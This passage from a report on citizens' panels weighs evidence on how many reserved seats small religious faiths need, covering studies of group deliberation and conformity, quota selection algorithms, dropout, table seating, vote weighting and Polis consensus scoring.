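| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman would have spoken for a little over three minutes in an average discussion, and each of the four men for about five and a half. With two women in the group, each woman's share of the speaking time rose to 16.6%, about halfway to an equal share. A third woman did not raise it further, and women spoke as much as men only when there were four of them. These figures give no particular reason to aim for three.

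Requiring unanimity raised the lone woman's share of speaking time to 17.9%, close enough to the men's that the difference could be due to chance. But adding more women under this rule brought no further gain, because it also favoured men when they were outnumbered. A single man among four women took 28.9% of the time. Karpowitz and colleagues think that people feel obliged to include everyone when everyone must agree. Unanimity raised the shares of lone men and lone women by about the same amount. But lone men already spoke more than lone women under majority rule, so the increase took them well above the rest of their group, while it only brought lone women roughly level with theirs.

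After the discussion, each participant privately named the most influential person in the group. In groups with one or two women, a woman came top 25% of the time under unanimity but only 13% of the time under majority rule. If sex had made no difference, both figures would have been close to 30%. No lone woman came top under majority rule, but there were only nine such groups, and chance alone would produce that result about one time in seven. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, linked the loss of influence to interruptions. When outnumbered women spoke under majority rule, negative interruptions outweighed positive ones, and the women then seemed less influential both to themselves and to others.

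The figures for lone women come from nine groups under majority rule and ten under unanimity, and one of the nine was so unusual that the researchers had to adjust for it. All the participants were white, and nobody moderated the discussions. A facilitator on a panel might notice that someone had said very little, though Karpowitz and colleagues point out that moderators often care more about airing different views than about equal time. Because every group had five members, adding a second woman also raised the women's share of the group from 20% to 40%, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the number of women or their percentage made the difference.

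Panels use something like both rules. Members at a table often look for wording everyone can accept, which resembles unanimity, and the full panel then votes. A lone believer may therefore get a fair hearing while her table is drafting, if the others actually wait for her agreement. She has less protection in the final vote. Even the 80% threshold on Kyle Redman's panels would let the majority on a panel of 100 ignore three members from a small faith.

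Group members who speak less do not always have less influence. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 Deliberative Polls, with 372 small groups and 5,736 participants, to see whether a group's average opinion moved towards the views its advantaged members held at the start. They counted men, the better educated and the better paid as advantaged, first separately and then in combination. Across 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue, they found almost no such tendency. Groups moved towards the advantaged members' views slightly less than half the time (44.7% to 48.5%), and the average movement never exceeded 0.015 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 1.

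This result does not contradict the experiment on women, because Luskin and colleagues measured opinions, not speaking time. Men could do most of the talking without moving the group's opinions towards their own initial ones, especially if women started with similar opinions.

The study is also weak evidence about a lone believer. Women are about half of any representative sample, and the researchers split education and income at the median, so the disadvantaged were typically around half of a group. They estimated that the results would barely change if only a fifth were disadvantaged, but one person in fifteen is a much smaller share, and she would barely affect their measure. Suppose that 14 people start at 0.8 on some question and the only Sikh in the group starts at 0.2. If she gives in completely, the group's average rises from 0.76 to 0.80. That rise of 0.04 is less than half of the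 average net change of opinion in these polls, which was 0.092, so it would look like an ordinary change of opinion.

Luskin and colleagues partly credit the format. Deliberative Polls do not ask participants for a joint decision, and their organisers firmly discourage votes or shows of hands during the discussions. Members of a citizens' panel have to agree on a text and vote on it, so they face more pressure to conform.

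### What an ally changes

The belief that a second member frees the first to speak owes much to the psychologist Solomon Asch. His *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes experiments in which groups of male students judged which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People judging alone almost never got it wrong. But all except one of the students in each group were Asch's accomplices, who on most rounds gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant's turn. Participants gave the majority's wrong answer about 37% of the time on those rounds.

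Asch then gave the participant one ally, who answered correctly, and errors fell to about a quarter of their earlier level. Errors rose sharply again if the ally later joined the majority, but much less if he left the room partway through. This is mildly reassuring for panels, where an ally is more likely to miss the last weekend through illness than to change sides.

Asch also varied the number of opponents. One opponent had hardly any effect, two had a moderate effect, and three produced nearly the full pressure. Adding more made little difference. If the same is true of panels, a lone believer is under about as much pressure on a panel of five as on a panel of fifteen, and her percentage of the panel matters less than whether anyone is on her side. That supports defining critical mass as a headcount, and it supports a headcount of two, since Asch got his large effect from one ally.

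Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, repeated the line experiment in Switzerland and confirmed the pressure to conform. Participants gave in about a third of the time, and at a similar rate on political statements, which are closer to what panels discuss. But participants in these experiments heard a row of people give the same answer and had no chance to argue, whereas panel members can ask one another for reasons.

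An ally need not belong to the same group. When Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines, he found that participants became more independent even when another person dissented by giving a different wrong answer. Matters of opinion seem to be different. Allen and Levine (1969), in *Consensus and Conformity*, found that a dissenter helped there only if he took the participant's side. A Muslim woman who wants human carers to wash patients may thus get more help from an Orthodox Jew who agrees with her than from a second Muslim who has no preference.

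This creates a conflict between two of the reasons for giving a faith several seats, which were to show the rest of the panel that believers disagree and to give each believer some company. Two members who disagree about care robots show that disagreement, but neither has an ally in the other on that question. With three members and two possible answers, at least two must agree, so a third seat guarantees that somebody has an ally. A member who disagrees with the other two is outvoted by only two to one within the faith, but may still not speak.

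### The 25% tipping point

People who want a percentage sometimes cite Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), who reported a tipping point of about 25% in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. They ran ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, participants were paired up, and each typed a name for the face in a photograph, earning money if the two names matched. After enough rounds, the whole group settled on one name. The researchers then added accomplices who always used the same alternative name. Nearly everyone switched to that name in groups where accomplices made up about a quarter or more of the members, but the old name survived where there were fewer.

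A panel lacks nearly all the features of this game that produce the threshold. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they switched because they were paid to match the next person they met. Panel members have preferences and are not paid to agree. The accomplices all pushed for the same name and ignored every reply, whereas members of a faith may disagree with each other and are supposed to listen. Participants also saw only the name their partner had typed, so nobody could give a good reason that might have been as persuasive as many repetitions.

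The 25% threshold varies even in naming games, since in the researchers' model it rises if people remember more of their past encounters. It is the share of stubborn people needed to overturn a habit, while a reserved seat is meant to ensure that the others hear something they do not know. A small faith could not make up 25% of a whole panel, nor the 30% cited for women in politics. At a table of eight, 25% would be two members, which agrees with Asch only by coincidence.

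### Evidence on religion itself

Religion appears in this research mainly where it divides a society into large communities. *Deliberating across Deep Divides* (Luskin, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2014) examines a Deliberative Poll held in 2007 around Omagh in Northern Ireland, where Catholic and Protestant parents discussed the future of local schools. The parents learned about the issue, changed some of their views on policy and came to think better of the other community. That is encouraging in a town where a bomb had killed 29 people less than nine years earlier. But the study compares parents before and after the event, so it cannot isolate the effect of sitting with someone from the other side. Both communities were also large enough for many of their members to attend, so nobody had to represent a faith alone.

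Two field experiments are closer in design, though neither involved a panel. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, randomly assigned young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, Nigeria, to mixed or unmixed computer classes. After 16 weeks, the men from mixed classes were no less prejudiced than those from unmixed classes, but they discriminated less against the other faith in games with real money. Mousa (2020), in *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, randomly assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian football teams or teams with some Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were later more willing to train with Muslims and to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, but they were hardly more likely to visit a restaurant in a mainly Muslim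 city.

These experiments suggest that contact between people of different religions changes how they behave towards those they meet, or expect to meet in a similar setting, more reliably than it changes their general attitudes. That might be enough for a panel, whose members only need to take one another's concerns seriously for a few weekends. But the classes and football teams in these experiments lasted for months and rarely required anyone to discuss religion.

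No published experiment seems to have varied the number of members of a small faith at a discussion table. SSRC's *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, by the researchers who ran the experiment on women, says that other kinds of inequality also need examination. Until someone does that work, applying the existing results to religion requires argument, and this is easier for some results than for others.

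Asch's result applies best to the panel because his participants differed from the majority only in what they thought, not in ethnicity, sex or creed. A believer whose objection nobody shares is in the same position, whatever her faith. The pair who called blue slides green also differed from the majority only in opinion. Both findings favour having two dissenters rather than one, although neither implies that the two must belong to the same faith.

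The experiment on women applies to some faiths and not others. A lone man did not face the same disadvantage as a lone woman. He spoke almost as much as each of the women around him under majority rule, and far more under unanimity. So being the only one of a kind is not enough to silence a person, contrary to Kanter's theory. The result better fits Dahlerup's argument about a group's standing in society. A Muslim on a panel in a country where many people distrust Muslims may well resemble the lone woman, so the results under majority rule are a reason to seat at least two. An Anglican on a Japanese panel probably has less to fear, and one seat might be enough, as it nearly was for women when the group had to be unanimous.

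The evidence from jury pools also favours one member, since most of the mixed pools had only one or two Black people and the gap in conviction rates still closed. But this finding applies poorly to a panel on AI. It concerns how juries treat defendants of the jurors' own race, under a rule that lets one person block a verdict, whereas the panel has no defendant and gives no one a veto.

The Australian and Bulgarian polls apply when the panel's question touches the faith and the other members know who belongs to it. People drafting rules for nursing-home robots could learn from an observant Jew at their table much as Australians learned from Aboriginal participants, but people discussing chip exports probably could not. The Australian poll compared having about three minority members with having none, so its results are as consistent with a minimum of one as with a minimum of three. None of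 the studies found that a third member added anything beyond what a second had already achieved.

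## What guaranteed seats cost, and where to seat the members

With so little evidence for a third member, the effect of the extra seats on everyone else matters. Suppose six faiths each have 1% of the population, and the organisers of a 100-seat panel guarantee each faith three seats. Members of the six faiths then hold 18 seats instead of six, and the other 94% of the population share the remaining 82. The six faiths get three seats for each per cent of the population, while everyone else gets 0.87. If everyone is equally willing to serve, a member of one of the six faiths is about 3.4 times as likely to get a seat as anyone else.

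The same 18 seats make up 36% of a panel of 50, and the ratio rises to 8.8. The table shows how many seats the six faiths hold together under different floors, and how much more likely their members are than other people to get a seat.

| Floor for each faith | 50 seats | 100 seats | 150 seats | 300 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 seats, 2.1 times | 6 seats, equal | 9 seats, equal | 18 seats, equal |
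| Two | 12 seats, 4.9 times | 12 seats, 2.1 times | 12 seats, 1.4 times | 18 seats, equal |
| Three | 18 seats, 8.8 times | 18 seats, 3.4 times | 18 seats, 2.1 times | 18 seats, equal |

"Equal" means that a proportional quota already meets the floor. A panel of 300 can have three members from each faith without favouring any, while a panel of 50 has to favour small faiths to include even one member from each.

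### Who pays for a floor

Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, point out that the volunteers' chances of selection always add up to the number of seats, so raising one group's chances lowers those of others. The loss to any one person is trivial. In a country of ten million adults, someone outside the six faiths would have about one chance in 115,000 of sitting on the 100-seat panel, instead of one in 100,000.

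The loss matters more to other small groups that have no floor, such as speakers of a minority language. Each added floor makes these groups more likely to be left out, which strengthens their case for a floor of their own. A group that makes up 1% of the population and does not overlap with the six faiths would be missing from 42% of panels of 100, up from 37% in a plain lottery. On panels of 50, the figure would rise from 61% to 71%.

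Extra seats also bring extra votes. If a panel adopts only proposals that 80% of its members support, 21 opponents can block a proposal on a panel of 100, so the 18 members from the six faiths would need three allies. On a panel of 50, 11 opponents are enough, so the 18 could block a proposal even if seven of them supported it. Members of six different faiths will rarely vote as a bloc, and organisers could give over-recruited members' votes less weight, but a critic of the result could still easily object to the extra seats.

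Organisers can avoid taking seats from anyone by enlarging the panel, as British Columbia did. With 112 seats, the rest of the population keeps the 94 it was due, and the organisers pay for 12 more people. The inequality shrinks only a little, to exactly three to one.

### When unequal chances are defensible

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, examined data from ten real panels. Even the fairest method they could devise left the volunteers least likely to be chosen with 26% to 65% of the average volunteer's chance of selection. An organiser might conclude that a ratio of 3.4 is not unusual.

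That comparison is misleading. Ordinary quotas make people's chances of selection unequal so that the panel better matches the population, but a floor above a faith's proportional share makes the match worse. Such a floor needs a different justification, such as the knowledge the faith's members bring or their past exclusion.

Belgium's plan for its German speakers is a closer precedent. It set aside two seats for a group that was due about half a seat. That is roughly four times the group's share, a bigger departure than three seats for a faith of 1% on a panel of 100. But it took only about a seat and a half from other groups, because the organisers did it for one group. A floor of three seats seems similarly defensible on an advisory panel of 100 or more, for one or two faiths that the panel's question plainly affects. Giving 36% of a 50-person panel to 6% of the population is much harder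 to defend, since the public's main reason to pay attention to a panel is that it looks like the public.

A single floor for "any small faith" takes far fewer seats from other groups. The six faiths together are due six seats on a panel of 100 and three on a panel of 50, so a joint floor of three takes none on average. But if a draw among the six faiths fills the six seats on the panel of 100, each faith gets no seat 33% of the time, and only 1.5% of panels include all six. On the panel of 50, the three seats go to three different faiths 56% of the time.

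A joint floor also puts very different people in one category. On the care of the dying, an Orthodox Jew may agree with a Catholic more often than with a Buddhist. In Pakistan, the category would combine atheists with Sikhs and Zoroastrians. A joint floor works best when the panel's question affects religious practice in general. For example, a Jain and a Jew could support each other in asking that a care robot respect dietary rules, even though their rules differ.

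### Finding enough volunteers

Guaranteed seats can't be filled if too few people from the faith volunteer. The ten pools that Flanigan and colleagues studied in 2021 had between 70 and 1,727 volunteers, with a median of about 317. In a pool of 300 that mirrors the population, a faith with 0.9% of residents has fewer than three volunteers 49% of the time. A faith with 1% has at least three volunteers 58% of the time, but if there are six such faiths, all six have at least three in only about 4% of pools.

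The simplest remedy is to send more letters. To be 95% sure of three volunteers from each of the six faiths, organisers need about 860 volunteers in total. Flanigan and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on self-selection, put the usual rate of volunteering at 2% to 5%, so organisers would have to send between 17,000 and 43,000 letters. Belgium's 1,170 volunteers would have been more than enough, while the 376 in North Rhine-Westphalia would have had about a one in seven chance of being enough. If members of the faiths volunteer half as often as other people, organisers need twice as many volunteers and letters.

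Sending more letters may not help where organisers draw places before they draw people, as they do in Germany. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) examines this two-level approach. For example, a faith that makes up 1% of the population might have all its members in 5% of municipalities, where they are a fifth of the residents. If the organisers draw 20 municipalities of equal size, there is a 36% chance that they pick none of those places, and then no members will receive a letter, however many are sent.

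Organisers can instead send more letters to places where many members of the faith live. Hindus are 17.9% of Leicester's residents and 1.7% of the population of England and Wales. If 3% of recipients volunteer, finding five more Hindu volunteers would take about 930 letters to Leicester or about 9,800 letters spread across the country. But all five would then come from one city and compete for the few seats that a regional quota gives the East Midlands. They would also know little about being the only Hindu family in a small town.

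Invitations through temples, synagogues and community associations would reach people outside such areas, but mainly people whom those bodies know. Nobody seems to have measured whom such invitations attract, but they would predictably favour regular attenders. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that a third of a faith's members attend services regularly and that they are four times as likely as the rest to volunteer through a congregation. Two thirds of the volunteers would then be regular attenders, and three members drawn from them would all be regular attenders 30% of the time, compared with 4% in an unbiased draw. A faith with paid staff and a mailing list will also respond better than one whose followers mostly practise at home. A congregation's leader may encourage members who will reliably give the official view.

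Personal recruitment also invites suspicion. In 2017 and 2018, an employee broke the rules by recruiting seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections. *Mini-Public Selection* reports that opponents of the assembly's recommendations then asked whether its membership was biased. Organisers who work with congregations should therefore ask them to forward a letter to everyone on their lists and never to nominate anyone. Organisers should still hold a draw among those who reply, and they can limit how many members come from one congregation. Flanigan and colleagues' selection program accepts such extra rules, and organisers can already use it to avoid seating two people from the same household.

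### How a selection program handles a floor

The program needs a list of volunteers with their answers, the quotas and the number of seats. The organisers enter a floor of three Sikhs as a lower limit, so every valid panel contains at least three. Finding a valid panel can be difficult because each volunteer counts towards several quotas at once. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Modern software can usually solve the problem anyway. If no valid panel exists, the organisers have to relax a quota or find more volunteers.

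Older programs filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. The one that Flanigan and colleagues tested gave some volunteers almost no chance of being picked on nine of the ten real panels.

Their own method works out the odds before it draws anyone. Suppose that four Sikhs volunteer for the 100-seat panel, named Amrit, Balbir, Charan and Dilip, and that the program starts with a few valid panels that all include the first three but not Dilip. It calculates how likely each panel should be to make the volunteers' chances as equal as possible. Dilip still has no chance, so the program searches for the valid panel that would do most to even out the chances, such as one with Dilip in Charan's place. It adds this panel to the list, recalculates the odds and searches again. When no further panel would make the chances more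 equal, it draws one panel from the list using the final odds.

The most common definition of "as equal as possible", called Leximin, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as it can be, then the second lowest, and so on. If the other quotas allow it, each of the four Sikh volunteers has a 75% chance of a seat. The other 296 volunteers in a pool of 300 average 33%. No program can lower the Sikhs' average, since three of the four must be seated. If exactly three Sikhs volunteer, all three are on the panel, and their ages, regions and schooling use up places in the other quotas.

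### False answers

Organisers can hardly check a volunteer's religion the way they can check an age or an address. If three Sikhs volunteer for a floor of three seats, a man who falsely says he is a Sikh becomes one of four people competing for those seats. His chance of selection rises from 33% to 75%, or from 17% to 75% if the panel has 50 seats. If selected, he takes a seat from one of the people the floor was meant to help.

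Leximin can make this worse, because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose an alternative called Goldilocks, which makes the following sum as small as possible:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance.

The sum grows when anyone's chance is far above or far below the average. In seven of nine real cases, Goldilocks brought both the highest and the lowest chance within 10% of their best possible values. Under Leximin, the highest chance was up to 3.5 times as high as it needed to be.

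This does little for a faith with four volunteers. Their average chance stays at 75%, which is 2.25 times the overall average on a panel of 100, so the first part of the sum cannot fall below 2.25. Baharav and Flanigan acknowledge that small groups can force high chances under any algorithm, and that Goldilocks may then fail to give the least favoured volunteers the best chance available. Their theorems also assume that each combination of answers in the pool is shared by more people than the panel has seats. For a 100-seat panel, a pool with only one young Sikh graduate from Leeds would not meet this assumption, because it would need over 100 people with the same answers.

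A larger pool is the better protection. If ten genuine Sikhs volunteer for the 100-seat panel, someone who pretends to be the eleventh gains nothing from the floor, because three seats among eleven people give each a 27% chance, below the average of 33%. On a panel of 50, it takes 17 genuine volunteers to remove the advantage. Organisers could also wait until they have closed the list of volunteers to announce which faiths have floors, though this would make the process less open.

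### Members who drop out

Six of the 34 people recruited for the Nuffield jury were missing at the end. At that rate, there would be a 55% chance that all three members of a faith stayed to the end. To be 95% sure of having three at the final vote, organisers would have to start with five. Doing this for six faiths would take 30 seats out of 100.

The dropout rate may be higher for some faiths. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) compare dropout in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in insecure housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. Panel members from a faith made up mostly of poor or recently arrived families would probably also drop out more often than average.

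Some organisers pay a complete second panel to attend on the first day, and others recruit extra people from groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate many possible sets of dropouts, and choose the standby members who would best restore the quotas on average. For a small faith, that could mean one or two standby members in place of two extra seats. But standby members can fill only the gaps that appear on or before the first day, so they can't replace someone who falls ill before the last weekend. There may also be no Sikh to put on standby, if the three on the panel were the only ones who volunteered.

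The calculation also assumes that people drop out independently, which is reasonable when members are chosen at random because they are unlikely to know each other. Recruiting through congregations undermines this assumption. Three members of one temple may all leave for the same festival or funeral, and a Saturday session could exclude every observant Jew on the panel.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) allows for such linked departures and for errors in the estimated dropout rates. Its program picks a panel that should hold up under the worst pattern of dropouts consistent with the estimates. The program is unusually protective of small groups because it measures each shortfall as a fraction of the group's upper quota and concentrates on the largest fraction. If a quota requires exactly three Sikhs, losing one counts as a shortfall of a third, while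 losing one of exactly 50 women counts as a fiftieth.

Organisers can also cap any volunteer's chance of selection, which may conflict with a floor. If four Sikhs volunteer and nobody's chance may exceed 50%, the panel will have at most two Sikhs on average, even before anyone drops out. Gambhir and colleagues found that stricter limits on individual chances made the shortfalls steadily worse.

### Choosing at random among all valid panels

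Leximin usually ends up with a short list of panels, which can harm a faith that has no quota. Suppose three Buddhists volunteer and each has a one-in-three chance of a seat. If the same panels on the list include all three, the final panel will have no Buddhists two-thirds of the time. If each were drawn separately, it would have none 30% of the time, even though each person's chance of a seat would be the same.

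de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, choose instead from all valid panels, each with the same probability. The result is the same as picking 100 volunteers at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a group passes, although that would take hopelessly long in practice. To test the method, they removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, and counted how often the panels met them anyway. Their method did so more often than the existing ones, which for a fair number of characteristics had no chance at all of meeting the missing quota.

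This method is useful to organisers who do not want to ask about religion, because it prevents members of a faith without a quota from being systematically excluded by accident. It cannot guarantee them a seat or make up for a shortage of volunteers. It also leaves individual chances of selection less equal than Leximin does, although a second version lets organisers set those chances beforehand. The basic version worked on 78 of 86 real cases and failed where there were unusually many quotas. A typical medium-sized assembly already has 20 to 30 quotas, so adding six for faiths could be a problem.

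### Where three members sit

Even if the organisers find and keep three members, enough for a critical mass on the panel, random seating will usually leave each of them as the only believer at her table. If a panel of 300 is split at random into 30 tables of ten, the three sit at different tables 91% of the time. On a panel of 100 with ten tables of ten, they do so 74% of the time, and any given member is the only believer at her table 83% of the time.

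Organisers can seat the three believers apart, seat them together, or put two at one table and one at another. The table below assumes that a panel of 100 sits at ten tables and that the organisers reshuffle the other 97 members at random for each session. The last three columns show the share of those 97 who have sat with at least one believer.

| Seating | Who has company | Tables without a believer | After 1 session | After 4 | After 8 |
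|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | Nobody | 7 of 10 | 28% | 73% | 93% |
| Two and one | Two of the three | 8 of 10 | 18% | 54% | 79% |
| Together | All three | 9 of 10 | 7% | 26% | 45% |

If the believers sit apart, most of the panel will meet one over several sessions, but each believer will be the only one at her table. If they sit together, they have company, and an ally on any question where they agree, but after eight sessions more than half of the panel will still not have sat with them. The organisers in Canberra seated Aboriginal participants together, but they had about fifty to place, enough to reach more than half of the groups.

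Most organisers rotate members, and the programs they use tend to separate allies. In *Now We're Talking*, Barrett, Gal and colleagues (2022) worked with the Sortition Foundation to help members exchange ideas with as many others as possible. Their program plans one session at a time, giving the most credit for seating two people together for the first time and less for each later meeting. In tests on data from seven assemblies, it clearly outperformed the Foundation's own tool, GroupSelect.

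For most members this is an improvement, but once two believers who want to support each other have met, the program becomes less and less likely to seat them together again. The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland had 104 members, 12 tables and 16 sessions. Under purely random seating, two given members would share a table 1.2 times on average, and 29% of pairs would never meet. Each of three believers would sit without the other two in about 14 of the 16 sessions.

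The program lets organisers set a minimum and a maximum for each group at every table. With three believers and twelve tables, the minimum has to be zero. A maximum of one keeps the believers apart, and a higher maximum leaves it to chance whether any of them sit together. The natural rule for a small faith would be "none, or at least two" at each table, but organisers can't set it because any range that includes zero and two also includes one.

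*A New Heuristic Algorithm for Balanced Deliberation Groups* (Barrett, Verpoort and Gal, 2024) describes a newer version of GroupSelect, which seats people at random and then swaps them to improve the mix or let more of them meet. The paper calls it "objectively difficult" to divide three people from one city fairly among ten tables, and advises organisers to merge such small categories into larger ones. If organisers merge Sikhs, Jains and Buddhists into "other religions", the program will try to spread the whole category evenly across the tables, and people of the same faith will mostly sit apart.

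GroupSelect can also keep people together, but only in one group. Organisers use this function mainly for members who do not want to be filmed. Three members from each of six faiths would form a single group of 18, fill almost all of two tables of ten, and hardly meet the rest of the panel. A better option, which GroupSelect allows, is to place two or three people by hand and let the program arrange everyone else around them.

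Organisers who assign seats by hand can also change the seating to suit the task. Believers could sit apart while the panel learns about the subject, so that more people hear from them, and in twos or threes when the panel drafts recommendations that touch on their faith. If one believer misses a drafting session, at most one other is then left as the only believer at a table. Organisers should ask the believers first, since they may not get on.

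When a panel does most of its work in themed groups, which theme a believer is assigned to matters more than which table they sit at. If a panel of 100 splits at random into five groups of 20 and only one group discusses care robots, there is a 51% chance that none of the three believers is in that group.

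## Whether weighting, witnesses or simulated members can replace people in the room

Reserved seats take places from other people, and a believer who gets one may still be at a different table when a subject that matters to her faith is discussed. Organisers may therefore prefer to accept the panel the lottery produces and make up for missing believers in another way. The cheapest way is to weight the votes afterwards.

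### Correcting the totals

Pollsters routinely weight their results. If too few young men answer a survey, the pollster counts each of them as slightly more than one person and everyone else as slightly less. In March 2023 YouGov surveyed 15,060 Australians and weighted their answers by age, gender, location and education, among other things, according to RMIT's *Opinion poll showing majority Indigenous support for the Voice is not fake*. Pollsters can combine weights with quotas, as a panel would. Essential Research's *Essential Report Disclosure Statement* (2024) lists quotas for age, gender and location, followed by weights for the same characteristics and for how people voted at the last election.

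The weight for a group is

share of the population ÷ share of the panel.

A group with 10% of the population and 5% of the seats gets a weight of 2. Unequal weights make a result less precise because the total depends more heavily on some people than on others. The effective sample size estimates how many people with equal weights would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

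| Panel | Weight of each believer | Weight of everyone else | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seats, one member from a faith of 2% | 2 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 100 seats, no member from a faith of 2% | none exists | 1 | 100 |
| 100 seats, 18 members from six faiths of 1% each | 1/3 | 1.15 | 91 |
| 50 seats, 18 members from six faiths of 1% each | 1/6 | 1.47 | 36 |

The panel without any believers looks best by effective size, which measures the precision of the overall total. That total can be precise even when it leaves out a small group.

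When a faith has one member on the panel, doubling her vote gives the faith its proper 2% of the count, but that 2% reflects only her view. If 30% of the faith favour robot carers and 70% oppose them, there is a 30% chance that she favours them, and the weighted count then shows the whole faith in favour. YouGov's survey would have included about 300 people from a group that size, so both views would have appeared in roughly the right proportions.

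If a faith has no members on the panel, the weighting formula divides by zero. On panels of 100 chosen by plain lottery, this happens 13% of the time for a faith with 2% of the population and 37% of the time for a faith with 1%. Organisers could merge the missing faith with a similar one that has members on the panel, for example by counting Hindus' votes for Sikhs as well. The totals for "other religions" would then be right, but the panel would know no more about what Sikhs think.

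Even a well-weighted vote is harder to interpret than a survey. The effective size assumes that people answer independently, but Spada and Peixoto point out that panel members stop being independent once they start talking to each other. They compare a panel to one treatment group in a trial that randomises whole groups. The usual correction for such a group divides its size, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r measures how much its members' answers resemble each other. If r is 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, 100 members provide as much information as about 17 independent people. The drop from 100 to 91 is minor by comparison. Because members influence each other, organisers should not present a weighted vote as an estimate of what the public would decide.

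### Extra voices without extra votes

Weighting is more useful when a small faith has more seats than its share of the population would give it. Suppose the organisers of a 100-seat panel give three seats to each of six faiths that each make up 1% of the population. If each of these 18 members has a third of a vote, they have six votes in total and the other 82 members have 94, which matches the population. All 18 can still raise objections, question experts and keep each other company.

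Weighting the votes answers part of the complaint about unequal chances. A member of the six faiths was about 3.4 times as likely as anyone else to get a seat, so dividing her vote by 3.4 gives everyone in the country the same expected voting power before the draw. Members of these faiths are still more likely to take part in the discussion, which was the purpose of the extra seats.

The weights also remove most of the believers' power to block a proposal. If a proposal needs 80% support, the 18 members on the panel of 100 would need 13 allies to stop it instead of three. On a panel of 50, they would need five allies instead of none. The weights might also help the panel's reputation. Spada and Peixoto cite a 2024 experiment by Germann in which even a minor loss of representativeness made citizens see a panel as noticeably less legitimate.

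Members may still dislike weighting. A woman who gives up several weekends and then learns that her vote counts for a third of her neighbour's could reasonably feel insulted, especially if her faith has a history of being excluded. Other members might also take her arguments less seriously. Telling everyone about the weights at the start would be fairer than surprising them at the end, but it could affect the whole discussion.

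A Deliberative Poll avoids some of this, because participants answer a confidential questionnaire and never vote as a group, so analysts can weight the answers without changing anything in the room. At the 2001 poll in Canberra, about 51 of some 390 participants were Aboriginal, roughly five times their share of the population. Weights of 0.19 for them and 1.12 for everyone else would have brought both groups back to their population shares, with an effective sample size of about 355. But according to Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling® on Reconciliation in Australia*, the poll aimed to gauge the opinions of both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. Separate averages serve that aim better than a combined one. A separate average for three Sikhs would work badly, because readers might be able to guess their individual answers.

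A panel that votes could publish a weighted count next to the ordinary one. On the 100-seat panel, the two counts would differ most, by 12 percentage points, if all 18 believers voted one way and everybody else voted the other. Most proposals would pass on both counts or fail on both. Organisers would have to protect the secrecy of the ballot, because weighting requires linking each vote to a religion, and a total ending in a third of a vote can reveal how a believer voted. Rounding the published percentages would help.

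If only one faith has three seats on a panel of 100, weighting corrects for two extra votes and probably isn't worth the resentment it would cause. It is more worthwhile on a panel of 50 where six faiths together hold 36% of the seats. Either way, weighting happens after the discussion, so it can reduce the votes of people who have spoken but can't add an argument that nobody made.

### Counting support group by group

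Weights can never give a small faith more than 1 or 2% of the total. Some organisers instead look for proposals that have support in every group, however small. The best-known tool for this is Polis, an open-source website for online consultations, where participants write short statements about a question and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. According to Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants accompanied Austria's national climate assembly in 2022, and Huang and colleagues used Polis with about a thousand American adults to draft a foundational document for language models. A faith with 1% of the population would have had about ten people in that group.

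The software sorts participants into groups with similar opinions and gives each statement a score, which its makers call group-informed consensus. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define it in two steps. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

P = (1 + number who agree) ÷ (2 + number who voted).

The added 1 and 2 set P to one half when nobody in a group has voted. The software then multiplies the estimates for all the groups, so a low P in any group pulls down the whole score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that a single small group united against a statement can stop it from scoring highly, even if all the other groups support it unanimously.

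A small faith benefits only if the software treats it as a group. Suppose 100 people vote on a proposal to fit motion sensors in every nursing-home room, and everyone outside the faith agrees.

| How the software sorts the 100 people | Score if the believers agree | Score if they object |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 60 and 40, with one believer among the 60 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Groups of 59 and 40, and one believer alone | 0.64 | 0.32 |
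| Groups of 57 and 40, and three believers together | 0.77 | 0.19 |

A lone believer in a group of 60 hardly affects the score. If she formed her own group, her objection would halve it. If three believers formed a group and all objected, they would cut the score to a quarter.

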